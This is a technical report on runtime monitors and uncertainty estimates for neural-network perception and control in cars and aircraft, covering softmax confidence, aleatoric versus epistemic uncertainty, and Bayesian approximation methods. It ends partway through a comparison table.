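# Uncertainty estimates and abstraction-based monitors for neural networks in safety-critical control

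## Why a learned controller needs a runtime monitor

A learned controller is a control system in which a trained neural network either chooses the action or supplies the perception that the action depends on. Engineers build such systems for cars, drones, aircraft and surgical robots, largely because nobody knows how to write rules by hand for finding a pedestrian or a runway in a camera image. Training derives those rules from examples instead. The trained network returns an answer for every image, even when the answer is wrong.

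A runtime monitor runs alongside the network and accepts or rejects each of its outputs. When it rejects an output, the system switches to a simpler fallback action or controller, such as braking or handing the controls to a person.

### One steering loop with a monitor in it

*End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016) describes an early NVIDIA system with a simple control loop. A network turns the pixels from one front-facing camera directly into steering commands. Its only training signal was the steering angle that human drivers had chosen. The network outputs 1/r, where r is the radius of the turn, so an output near zero keeps the car going straight. As the car moves, the camera records a slightly different view, and the network computes the next command.

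A runtime monitor for this car would sit between the network and the steering. It would read each image, the resulting command, or values computed inside the network, and then either pass the command on or block it. If it blocks the command, a fallback has to act at once, perhaps by slowing the car and alerting the driver, and designing a safe fallback is a separate problem.

PilotNet, NVIDIA's network, has few other places to put a check. *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning* (2017) notes that no hard boundary separates the parts that extract features from the parts that steer. The network has no separate step that computes the lane's position, as a hand-built controller might, so a safety engineer has no such number to test.

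### Layers, neuron values, ReLU and softmax

A neural network is a chain of functions called layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers and returns another, so a network with three layers computes f(x) = f₃(f₂(f₁(x))). PilotNet has nine layers. One rescales the pixel values, five convolutional layers slide small sets of weights across the image, and three fully connected layers lead to the steering command.

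Every number in a layer's output is a neuron value. The neuron multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products (usually with a constant), and applies a simple non-linear function. The usual choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which replaces negative numbers with zero. For example, if a neuron has weights 0.5 and −1 and no constant, incoming values of 4 and 1 give the sum 1, which the ReLU leaves unchanged. Incoming values of 1 and 4 give −3.5, so the neuron value is 0. The weights stay fixed after training, so in an ordinary network the same image always produces the same neuron values. A monitor can read these values at a chosen layer, called the watched layer.

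PilotNet ends in a single number. A classifier, which assigns one label from a fixed list, ends in one raw score per label, and the softmax function turns these scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. For scores z₁ to zₖ, the softmax output for label i is

exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₖ)).

The softmax function converts scores of 2, 1 and 0 to 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Engineers often call the largest of these the network's confidence, but it is not necessarily the probability that the label is right.

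### No answer key during operation

During testing, an engineer compares each output with a label supplied by a person, but there are no labels on the road. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues explain in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2025) that monitors for older machines could work without labels because the relevant facts were easy to measure. For example, to keep a factory robot from hitting a human, a monitor can compare the robot's braking distance with the distance to the nearest obstacle detected by a laser.

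The same survey describes a case where this fails. An emergency braking system should stop the car for a pedestrian but only slow it slightly for another moving vehicle. A laser cannot tell the two apart, and a car that stops for every object is of little use. The camera image contains the information needed to distinguish them, but nobody can write a rule that identifies a pedestrian from raw pixel values. An independent check on the network would therefore need a second perception system about as good as the first.

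So the monitor has to rely on indirect signs of error. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023) list four kinds in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*. A second sensor may disagree with the camera. Physical knowledge may rule out an output, as when a detected car appears to jump fifty metres between two frames. The outputs may be inconsistent over time, with a pedestrian appearing in one frame, disappearing in the next and then reappearing. Finally, the network's own decision mechanism may provide evidence of an error.

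Checks based on redundancy, physics and consistency over time work for any perception software, learned or not. A neural network also provides evidence from its internal workings. The rest of this report covers methods that use this evidence, namely uncertainty estimates and monitors that compare neuron values with recorded ones. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues, 2026) reports that guidance from EASA, the European aviation safety agency, lists the model's input, its output and its internal representation of the situation as things to monitor. The paper describes the internal representation as the critical gap.

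### Why softmax confidence is not enough

A classifier already computes a softmax output, so a monitor can use it as evidence without extra network computation. For example, the monitor could reject every prediction whose confidence falls below 0.95.

Cheng and colleagues tested such a score on inputs that have no correct label. They trained a classifier on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and then gave it 10,000 pictures of clothing from Fashion-MNIST. About 4,000 of these pictures received a digit label with a probability between 0.95 and 1, so the 0.95 threshold would have accepted them.

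Part of the reason is that softmax divides a total of 1 among the available labels, however poorly they all fit. Its output depends only on the differences between scores, so −98, −99 and −100 give the same output as 2, 1 and 0. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that ReLU networks almost always give high-confidence predictions far from their training data. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (2020) states the result as a limit, in which the softmax output for one of the labels tends to 1 as an input x is multiplied by a growing factor δ.

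A ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and inside each region every score is a linear function plus a constant. An input that moves outward along a straight line eventually enters a region it never leaves. From then on, the scores and the gaps between them grow in proportion to δ. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give a top probability of 0.67, while 20, 10 and 0 give 0.99995, even though the evidence for the label is no stronger.

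Pixel values are bounded, so camera images cannot be arbitrarily far from the training data, and the theorem alone does not account for the clothing pictures. Hein and colleagues address images separately, with a training method that lowers confidence away from the data. A simpler remedy is to divide all the scores by a constant before the softmax. With a constant of 3 and a cutoff of 0.6, Cheng and colleagues filtered out a large part of the clothing while maintaining performance on the digits. They acknowledge that one collection of clothing does not represent all unfamiliar inputs well, so it would be rash to use the same constant and cutoff in a car.

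Softmax confidence is still useful despite these problems. Even if it is too high everywhere, it can be lower, on average, for wrong answers than for right ones, and only this ordering matters for a monitor with a well-chosen threshold. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) reviews the evidence and finds that elaborate alternatives have rarely beaten softmax confidence at picking out wrong predictions. In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) compared confidence with a distance computed from neuron values, on a classifier of small photographs that was right 93 percent of the time. In random pairs of one wrong and one right prediction, confidence ranked the wrong one as more suspect 92 percent of the time, compared with 82 percent for the distance. Adding the distance to the confidence-based scores made the ranking worse. This was one training run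 on clean images, so it has no bearing on unfamiliar inputs, but it is a reason not to assume that using neuron values must help.

The better argument for looking inside the network is that the softmax output discards information. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, show this for an image classifier whose last internal layer has 768 neuron values. Near any given input, the top softmax probability responds, to a first approximation, to changes in only one direction of that 768-dimensional space and not to changes in the other 767. Much of what a distance in that space measures duplicates the confidence score. Shin and Kim therefore removed the main directions of variation and measured how unusual the remainder was for the predicted class. Combined with confidence, this measure matched or improved the ranking of errors in 382 of 385 combinations of network and altered test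 set. The gain depended on what they measured, which may be why Gogulapati's simpler distance failed.

### False alarms and misses

A monitor raises a false alarm when it rejects a correct output, and it misses when it accepts a wrong one. Either error is easy to eliminate alone. For example, a monitor that rejects every output never misses, but it also prevents the car from driving.

The literature mostly uses the terms "false positive" and "false negative", which can be confusing because they can describe errors of either the network or its monitor. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) studies a network that finds the runway in images taken during landing. In that paper, a false positive of the network is a box drawn where there is no runway, while a false positive of the monitor is a correct output that the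 monitor rejected.

A monitor's failure to warn has already drawn a regulator's attention. Tesla's driver-assistance system, FSD, relies on cameras alone, so Tesla added a "degradation detection system" that is meant to notice when the view is poor and warn the driver to take over. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, lists nine crashes in reduced visibility, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the detection system did not detect conditions such as glare or airborne dust, or did not alert the driver until immediately before impact. The defect remains an allegation, and the nine crashes don't show how often the system misses poor visibility or warns drivers unnecessarily.

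An alert that comes too late is little more useful than no alert. A car travelling at 30 metres per second with a camera that delivers ten frames a second moves three metres between frames, and it keeps moving until the monitor reacts. Much of NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter sent to Tesla in July 2026, therefore concerns timing. NHTSA asks how long after the view is first obscured the system detects the problem, issues an alert, and disengages.

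### Stated conditions, training data and correctness

Tesla's detector checks the driving conditions, not whether the network's answer is wrong. Researchers often conflate these two things with a third, unfamiliarity. The three are easy to distinguish in the example of landing an aircraft.

The operational design domain is the set of conditions, specified in advance, under which the system is meant to work. For runway detection, Dario and colleagues require clear daylight without fog or rain, a fully visible runway with distinctive markings, and an aircraft inside a defined approach cone, between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway and at most 4 degrees to either side. An aircraft five miles out is outside the domain, and a monitor can establish this from satellite positioning without running the network.

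An out-of-distribution input is one unlike those produced by the process that generated the training data. Dario and colleagues trained their network on synthetic images made with Google Earth Studio. If a faulty camera speckled the image with noise during an approach in perfect weather, well inside the cone, every stated condition would hold, but the training set would contain nothing like that image. An input can also be in distribution but outside the domain. Before the team cleaned the training set, about 36 percent of its images lay outside the approach cone, and such images would be in distribution for any network trained on them.

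*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) defines the model scope of a network f as the set of inputs x for which its output is the true answer Ω(x), so that f(x) = Ω(x). If the landing network finds no runway in an image that shows one, the image is outside its scope. Another network, trained on the same images from different initial weights, may find the runway, and then the image is inside that network's scope.

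Familiar inputs can fall outside the scope. For example, on an ordinary daylight approach like those that fill the training set, the network may draw its box so loosely that it barely overlaps the runway. In the landing study, about one in eight uncorrupted test images passed checks of both the aircraft's position and attitude and simple image statistics, but the network still got them wrong. Unfamiliar inputs can also fall inside the scope. With the lightest added camera noise, the network was still right on 68 percent of the images. A monitor that tests only for unfamiliarity will therefore miss errors like the badly drawn box and raise false alarms on noisy images that the network handles correctly.

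It is also hard to define when an input is unfamiliar. Guérin and colleagues gradually brightened a set of test photographs and watched a classifier's accuracy fall from 94 percent to 80, then 55, then 38. No brightness level marks the end of the training distribution. (The exception is an object of a kind that is not among the labels, such as clothing shown to a digit classifier, where the network cannot be right.) Guérin and colleagues conclude that researchers should judge monitors by whether they reject wrong predictions, which anyone with labelled test data can count. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) takes the same position and adds that the network often gets even some training inputs wrong. I see no good objection to evaluating monitors this way, but a monitor in operation still has to decide whether to reject a prediction without knowing the true answer Ω(x).

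Researchers have not settled on a vocabulary for monitors. Dario and colleagues classify monitors by the data they use, so any monitor that uses neuron values counts as a model-scope monitor, even if its inventors presented it as a detector of out-of-distribution inputs. Valentin and colleagues use "out-of-model-scope" for an image in which the network has failed to pick out enough task-relevant features, such as runway edges and markings. This definition concerns the network's internal representation, so an image could meet it even if the network happened to predict the runway corners correctly.

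## Two kinds of uncertainty in a prediction

During operation, a monitor can't check a prediction against the true answer, but it can use an estimate of how uncertain the prediction is. Suppose a network has to judge whether the road ahead is clear. Its prediction may be uncertain because thick fog hides so much that nobody could do better than give odds, however many foggy images they had studied. The prediction may also be uncertain when the image is sharp, because it shows something that never appeared in the training data, such as an overturned trailer, which a person would recognise at once.

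Uncertainty caused by the fog is aleatoric, from the Latin *alea*, a roll of the dice. Uncertainty caused by the missing trailers is epistemic, from the Greek word for knowledge. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) introduces the usual account, in which more training data can reduce epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty.

*Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) defines the two kinds precisely for numerical answers. If x is the input and Y the true answer, aleatoric uncertainty is Var(Y|x), the variance of the true answer across all situations that produce the same input x. Any other uncertainty in the prediction is epistemic, whether it comes from too few examples to determine the weights or from an unsuitable type of model.

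This definition depends on what x contains. A die roll is random to someone who sees only the die, but someone who had measured every relevant physical quantity could predict it. Similarly, adding a radar that penetrates fog changes x and removes some of the uncertainty that was aleatoric with the camera alone. Jain and Bates (2025) conclude in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* that high aleatoric uncertainty calls for richer data, such as another sensor, while high epistemic uncertainty calls for more training examples of the same situation.

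### Splitting the total

The standard formulas need predictions from several networks that all fit the training data. These networks may be samples from the posterior, the probability distribution over the weights given the training data, or members of an ensemble, a group of networks trained separately on the same task.

For a classifier, the measure of uncertainty is entropy. A prediction that gives label k the probability pₖ has entropy

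H(p) = −Σₖ pₖ log₂ pₖ,

measured in bits. It is 0 when one label has probability 1, and with two labels it reaches its maximum of 1 bit when both have probability 0.5. If there are M members, member m predicts p⁽ᵐ⁾, and p̄ is the average of their predictions, then

H(p̄) = (1/M) Σₘ H(p⁽ᵐ⁾) + I.

The left side is the total uncertainty. The average entropy of the members is the aleatoric estimate, and the remainder I, called the mutual information, is the epistemic estimate. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Wimmer, Sale and colleagues, 2022) explains the reasoning. If we knew which member was right, only that member's entropy would remain. We don't know, so the formula averages over the members. The mutual information is therefore the average number of bits of uncertainty that knowing the right member would remove. It is zero exactly when all members give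 the same prediction.

For a network that predicts a number, such as a steering command, each member outputs a mean μₘ and a variance σₘ². The law of total variance then gives

Var(y|x) = (1/M) Σₘ σₘ² + (1/M) Σₘ (μₘ − μ̄)²,

where μ̄ is the average of the means. The average of the variances is the aleatoric estimate, and the variance of the means is the epistemic one. *A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning* (2025) computes the two terms in just this way. PilotNet outputs a steering command without a variance, so an ensemble of PilotNets would supply only the epistemic term.

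### Three cases in bits

Suppose each member outputs a probability that the road is clear. An output of 0.99 or 0.01 has an entropy of about 0.08 bits, because 0.99 × 0.0145 + 0.01 × 6.64 ≈ 0.08.

| Case | Members' outputs | Average output | Total | Aleatoric estimate | Epistemic estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | all 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | half 0.99, half 0.01 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
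| C | all 0.99, on a strange input | 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

Fog should produce case A, because every member has learned that both outcomes are about equally likely for such images. In case B, each member outputs a probability close to 0 or 1, but the members disagree. The average output is 0.5 in both cases, so distinguishing them requires looking at the individual predictions.

Case C is the hardest because the members agree on a wrong answer. If the strange input is the overturned trailer, they all predict that the road is clear. They learned from the same images, usually with the same architecture, so they can easily share an error. They would also output 0.99 on an ordinary empty road, so every term in the formula would be the same for both inputs. *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation* (2026) warns that the epistemic estimate can vanish as networks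 grow, which would make such false agreement more common.

### An obstacle in the middle of the road

*Uncertainty Quantification with Statistical Guarantees in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control* (Michelmore, Wicker et al., 2019) describes a car that finds an obstacle in the middle of the road. The controller gives equal probability to steering left and right. If it chooses the command with the lowest expected squared error, it chooses the average of the two and drives straight at the obstacle.

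Let a left swerve be −0.3 and a right swerve +0.3, each correct half the time. Driving straight, at 0, is always wrong by 0.3, so its expected squared error is 0.09. Swerving right is exactly correct half the time and wrong by 0.6 the other half, so its expected squared error is 0.18. Driving straight therefore has half the expected squared error of a swerve, even though it causes a crash.

Whether the uncertainty is aleatoric or epistemic depends on what the human demonstrators did. Suppose they met many such obstacles and passed about half on the left and half on the right. The variance is then in the data, and more recordings would show the same split. Each well-trained member outputs a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.09, so the aleatoric estimate is 0.09 and the epistemic estimate is 0. *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies* (Keller, Bloße and colleagues, 2026)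 likewise classifies the uncertainty as aleatoric when the people demonstrating a task to a robot solve it in several valid ways.

Now suppose the demonstrators never met such an obstacle. Half the members happen to swerve left and half right, each with a variance near zero. The average command is still 0 and the total is still 0.09, but all of it is now epistemic, and a few relevant recordings could reduce it. Uncertainty can also fall between the two kinds. For example, the demonstrators may have gone left only when a car outside the camera's view was blocking the right. A wider lens would reduce this uncertainty, but more recordings from the same camera would not.

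The two situations also differ in how easily a monitor can detect them. If the demonstrators swerved both ways and the networks output a single number, training with squared error teaches every member to drive straight. A monitor that measures only disagreement between members then misses the coming crash, because they all give the same command. Michelmore and colleagues divide the steering range into intervals and treat each as a class, so a prediction can show two peaks, and their controller takes the most likely class instead of the average. Either swerve may then be safe, provided the controller does not change sides from one frame to the next, and rejecting the command merely because two good options exist would be a false alarm.

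### Can the two kinds be separated?

Researchers have questioned the distinction itself since at least 2009, when Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen concluded that calling an uncertainty aleatoric or epistemic is a subjective choice that modellers make to show which uncertainties they intend to reduce. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents*, cite that conclusion and argue that popular definitions contradict each other even in toy examples. In one example, a learner has narrowed the probability of a label to two candidates, 0 and 1, which is an extreme version of case B. Researchers who define epistemic uncertainty as disagreement consider it to be at its maximum here, while those who count how many models remain plausible put it close to the minimum, because only two are left.

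Wimmer and colleagues object to mutual information on similar grounds. A uniform distribution over all probabilities between 0 and 1 would seem to represent complete ignorance, yet its mutual information is only about 0.28 bits, compared with 0.92 in case B. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) trace much of the confusion to researchers using the words "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for many distinct quantities. They show that mutual information is at best an estimate of how much the uncertainty would fall with more data, and that this estimate can be very inaccurate.

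*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that this complaint is correct. In its example, a hidden fair coin decides the label at one location, but all the training data come from a second location, where the labels are coin flips unrelated to the hidden one. The mutual information between the hidden coin and the label at the first location is 1 bit, so the standard measure counts all the uncertainty about that label as epistemic. But no amount of further data from the second location reduces this uncertainty, so it cannot be epistemic under the standard definition. A single observation at the first location would remove it. A fleet that records only daytime driving could have much the same problem with driving at night.

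This example also shows that the uncertainty in case A may be reducible, even though the formula classifies it as aleatoric. Every member that learns the best available prediction outputs 0.5, so the formula gives 1 bit of aleatoric uncertainty, although a single observation elsewhere would have settled the question. The formula uses only the members' predictions, so its result is accurate about the world only to the extent that the members represent what is known.

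A separate objection is that the two estimates tend to rise and fall together. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) applied the entropy formula to twelve methods on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The rank correlation between the two estimates, which is 1 when they put all the images in the same order, was between 0.78 and 0.99. Some correlation is unavoidable because ambiguous images are also rarer in the training data, but Mucsányi and colleagues estimate that this alone would produce a correlation of at most 0.45.

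Later evidence is more favorable to the formulas. In *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) took 13 real tables of data and generated the answers from known random processes, so that they could calculate the true uncertainties. The true aleatoric and epistemic values had an average rank correlation of 0.42 when they defined epistemic uncertainty as the spread of the functions still plausible given the data. A plain ensemble's two estimates were slightly less correlated. But across 17 methods, the rank correlation between estimated and true values ranged from 0.42 to 0.86 for aleatoric uncertainty and from 0.16 to 0.69 for epistemic uncertainty. The epistemic figures use a stricter definition that includes the predictor's own error. These were regression problems on tables, so the figures may not carry over to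 camera images.

Separating the two kinds of uncertainty seems to work best when the data includes a direct measure of ambiguity. In *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026), the aleatoric score for a set of texts correlated at 0.78 with disagreement among human annotators, but it tracked disagreement only where the training data recorded it. For the obstacle, the equivalent data would be recordings of many drivers meeting the same scene, which few driving datasets are likely to contain.

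### When every member is wrong in the same way

Both formulas leave out systematic error. If an engineer fits straight lines to data that follow a curve, every line misses the curve in the same places, and more data only make the lines agree more closely. Wimmer and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that analysts often omit this source of uncertainty because it is hard to treat formally.

Flexible networks have the problem too, because training methods that prevent overfitting also smooth away real detail. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position: Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete*, trained an ensemble of ten networks on a curve that oscillates rapidly at one end, where the data contain almost no noise. All ten failed to fit the oscillations, yet the epistemic estimate stayed low there. The aleatoric estimate rose far above the true noise because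 each network learns its variance from its training errors. If its predicted mean is off by 0.3 and the true noise variance is 0.01, the variance that best fits the data is 0.3² + 0.01 = 0.10.

This mislabelling matters less for a monitor because the error still appears in the total uncertainty, where a threshold can catch it. For the overturned trailer, however, the network had no training errors to learn from, so neither uncertainty term necessarily rises and the threshold may miss the error.

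The results of Wizgall and colleagues support the same conclusion. They split a predictor's expected squared error into noise, the spread of the functions that remain plausible, and the squared gap between the predictor and the average of those functions. Every method's epistemic estimate tracked the spread more closely than it tracked the sum of the spread and the gap. Jiménez and colleagues therefore advise treating epistemic estimates in safety-critical systems as lower bounds and checking for systematic error separately, on held-out data. *Can we trust our models?* (2026) proves that the spread of a suitably calibrated model cannot encode this kind of bias, but still holds that such a model can be trusted locally.

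### A ranking may be enough

A monitor does not have to determine why a prediction is uncertain. As with softmax confidence, it may only need to rank predictions correctly by uncertainty. Kirchhof and colleagues recommend starting from the task, such as declining to answer, and treating the various uncertainty estimates as tools for that task. Their example is a system that measures both how far an input lies from the training data and how uncertain the softmax output is, and rejects the input if either value is too high.

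Total uncertainty is usually a better score for accepting or rejecting a prediction than the epistemic part alone. A monitor that rejects when the mutual information exceeds 0.5 bits would reject case B but accept case A, where the prediction is no better than a coin toss. A threshold of 0.5 bits on the total would reject both. Separating the two kinds of uncertainty is useful afterwards, when engineers decide whether to collect more recordings or fit another sensor.

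The best score also depends on the task. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) compared epistemic estimates on a set of small photographs and found that the best method differed across the usual tests, so a method that is good at spotting unfamiliar inputs may not be good at finding avoidable errors. Mucsányi and colleagues tested how well the scores ranked wrong predictions above right ones on familiar images, and most methods came within 0.014 of an ordinary classifier on a scale from 0 to 1. Keller and colleagues add that a score can do well in such tests just by rejecting ambiguous inputs, and that the ranking is not guaranteed to be correct when the underlying estimate is too low.

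The ranking fails in case C. The trailer's total uncertainty is 0.08 bits, the same as for an empty road on which the members are rightly confident, so every threshold that accepts the empty road also accepts the trailer. A monitor can reject the trailer while accepting the empty road only if the members disagree on inputs like the trailer, or if the monitor uses information besides their outputs, such as the input's distance from the training data.

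## How networks are made to estimate their own uncertainty

Ordinary training produces one network, but the entropy and variance formulas need more than one. An engineer can sample more networks from the posterior, train an ensemble, or keep the single network and measure how far each input lies from the training data. Each option adds work in training or at runtime and distorts the estimate in some way.

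### Bayes' rule for network weights

Bayesian methods start from a prior p(w), which assigns a probability to every possible setting w of the weights before training. A common choice is a bell curve centred on zero for each weight. The likelihood p(D|w) is the probability that a network with weights w gives to the answers recorded in the training data D. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior:

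p(w|D) = p(D|w) p(w) / p(D).

To predict the answer y for a new input x, the Bayesian approach averages the predictions of all possible networks, weighting each by its posterior probability:

p(y|x, D) = ∫ p(y|x, w) p(w|D) dw.

Suppose only two networks were possible, each with prior probability 0.5. Network A assigns the recorded answers a probability of 0.08 and network B assigns them 0.02, so their posterior probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. If A assigns a probability of 0.9 to the road being clear and B assigns 0.4, the Bayesian prediction is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.80.

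Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) note in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* that the integral has no closed form for neural networks. The weights act through many layers of non-linear functions, and the posterior has many separate peaks, known as modes. Listing every possible network is also impossible because each weight can take any value, and trying just ten values for each of 100,000 weights would mean evaluating 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ networks. Practical methods therefore replace the integral with an average over M networks, (1/M) Σₘ p(y|x, wₘ), and differ mainly in how they choose the weights wₘ.

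Ordinary training finds one of the peaks, ŵ, because minimising the usual loss plus a penalty on large weights amounts to maximising p(D|w) p(w). Several of the methods below start from ŵ.

### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which Radford Neal applied to neural networks in the 1990s, comes closest to sampling from the true posterior. It treats all possible weight settings as a landscape that is lowest where the posterior is highest. The algorithm places a particle at the current weights, gives it a random push and simulates its slide in many small steps. Computing the slope at each step takes a pass through the whole training set. The algorithm then either accepts the end point as the next sample or stays at the current weights, using a rule that corrects for simulation errors. After enough repetitions, the samples follow the posterior.

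The method requires an enormous amount of computation. Izmailov and colleagues ran it on a 20-layer classifier with about 41,000 images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Each sampled network took 70,248 steps. Collecting 720 networks took as much computation as 60 million ordinary passes through the data, spread over 512 of Google's AI chips. A monitor would then have to run all 720 networks on every camera frame. Izmailov and colleagues recommend the method only as a reference for judging methods that need less computation.

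Even with this much computation, nobody can verify that the samples cover the whole posterior. Separate runs reached different regions of weight space but gave similar predictions for most test images.

Recent samplers save time by starting from good weights. *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles* (2025) starts each run from a member of a trained ensemble and reports better results in less time than an established Hamiltonian-type sampler. Large datasets remained a limitation, which *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?* (2026) tries to remove by computing each step from a small random part of the data. This takes less computation but introduces errors that the sampler must control.

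### Mean-field variational inference

Variational inference replaces sampling with optimisation. The engineer picks a simple family of distributions q(w) and searches it for the member closest to the posterior. In the mean-field version, every weight has its own bell curve with mean μᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ, independent of all the others. Training maximises

E_q[log p(D|w)] − KL(q ‖ p(w)),

where the first term rewards weights that explain the data. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far q has moved from the prior. Training has to learn two numbers per weight instead of one. At runtime, the monitor draws perhaps 50 sets of weights from q and runs the network once with each.

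Assuming that the weights are independent distorts the result. Suppose that two weights each have variance 1 under the true posterior and their correlation is 0.9. The closest independent distribution, by the measure that variational inference uses, gives each weight a variance of only 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. If a prediction depends on the sum of the weights, the sum's true variance is 1 + 1 + 2 × 0.9 = 3.8, but the approximation gives 0.38, a tenth of that. A monitor with a threshold on variance would then accept predictions that it should reject.

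Mean-field approximations can underestimate the uncertainty in the gap between two separate clusters of training data, a related weakness that Keller and colleagues mention and that a 2019 study described. For a driving network trained on city streets and motorways, an ordinary country road might lie in such a gap.

### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout began as a way to prevent overfitting by setting randomly chosen neuron values to zero during training, so that the network can't rely on any single neuron. In 2016, Gal and Ghahramani proposed leaving dropout on after training and interpreting the random variation in the output as an approximation to the Bayesian posterior. The monitor runs the same network T times on one input, with different neurons dropped each time, to get outputs f₁ to f_T. The mean f̄ is the prediction, and the variance (1/T) Σₜ fₜ² − f̄² is the uncertainty estimate. The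 method needs only one trained network, but it multiplies the running time by T unless the hardware can process the passes in parallel.

*Spatial Uncertainty Sampling for End to End Control* (Amini, Soleimany and colleagues, 2018) applied the method to steering. The team trained a network much like PilotNet on seven hours of driving and ran it in real time on a Toyota Prius. Neighbouring values in a convolutional layer are similar, so dropping individual values removes little information. The team therefore dropped whole feature maps, each of which contains all the values that one small set of weights produces across the image. This lowered the average ratio of error to estimated variance from 2.67 to 1.74, so large errors were less likely to come with low estimated uncertainty. The planned controller would combine the network's command with the human driver's, giving the driver more weight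 as the variance rises.

The variance was higher in tight turns, which were rare in the training data, and Amini and colleagues took this as a sign that the method responds to missing data. The larger steering commands that tight turns need could also explain it. Suppose the last step of a steering network multiplies one neuron value a by a weight w, and dropout keeps the neuron with probability p. To leave the average unchanged, dropout scales the kept value up to wa/p. The variance of the output is then (wa)²(1 − p)/p, which is (wa)² when p is 0.5 and 0.11(wa)² when p is 0.9. This formula includes the dropout rate and the size of the command, but not the number of training examples, so the variance in tight turns could be high even with plenty of data. The effect is less simple in a real network, which has many neurons, but engineers should at least check a threshold on dropout variance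 on sharp turns that the training set covers well.

### The Laplace approximation

The Laplace approximation, which David MacKay applied to neural networks in 1992, turns an ordinary trained network into a Bayesian one. Training finds a peak ŵ of the posterior, where the slope is zero, so near ŵ the log posterior is approximately a constant minus ½(w − ŵ)ᵀH(w − ŵ). H is the Hessian, a table of curvatures with one entry for each pair of weights. The posterior is therefore approximately a bell curve with mean ŵ and covariance H⁻¹. When the peak is flatter, the data determine the weights less closely, because many other weights would fit nearly as well.

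Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues (2025) point out in *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* that the size of H grows with the square of the number of weights. For a network with a million weights, H would have 10¹² entries and need about four terabytes of memory. The usual remedy is to treat only the last layer as uncertain. With 512 incoming neuron values and ten labels, that layer has 5,120 weights, and H has a manageable 26 million entries. The monitor runs the rest of the network once and repeats only the last layer with different weights, which adds little runtime.

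The approximation covers only one peak of the true posterior and gives it a symmetric shape, whatever the posterior actually looks like. The last-layer version also always assigns the same uncertainty to two inputs that produce the same neuron values just before the last layer, even if one shows an empty road and the other an overturned trailer.

### Deep ensembles

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell introduced deep ensembles in 2017 as a simple alternative to these methods, although researchers had been combining networks since at least 1990. The engineer trains the same architecture several times on the same data. Each run starts from different random weights and uses the data in a different random order, so it usually ends at a different peak. In operation, every trained network processes every input. The average of their outputs is the prediction, and the entropy or variance formula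 converts their disagreement into an estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

An ensemble of five networks needs five times the training, memory and computation of one network, though its members can run in parallel. *Hands-on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2020) says the main drawback of ensembles is that they do not estimate the uncertainty around each peak of the posterior distribution, because each member is a single set of weights.

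Jordahn and colleagues tested whether adding that local uncertainty improves ensembles, using four datasets of photographs, text and molecules. They trained each network 30 times, fitted a Laplace approximation or a similar distribution around each result, and combined the results into ensembles of up to 20 members. They ranked five methods by the probability each gave to the correct answers. Ordinary training came last for single networks, with an average rank of 4.6, but first for ensembles of ten, with an average rank of 2.2. The Bayesian versions were better at detecting unfamiliar data but often made worse predictions on familiar data. Making a network Bayesian is therefore probably worthwhile for a team that can run only one, but a team that can run ten has little reason to do it.

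### Approximate Bayesian inference or variation between training runs?

Researchers disagree about what the variation among an ensemble's predictions measures. In the Bayesian interpretation, the members are samples from different peaks of the posterior, and averaging them approximates the predictive integral. Izmailov and colleagues could test this claim because they had Hamiltonian Monte Carlo samples, which required heavy computation, to compare with the ensemble.

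| Method | Accuracy on ordinary images | Same label as the Hamiltonian reference | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 89.6% | 94.0% (one run against two others) | 70.9% |
| Single network | 83.4% | 85.5% | 71.0% |
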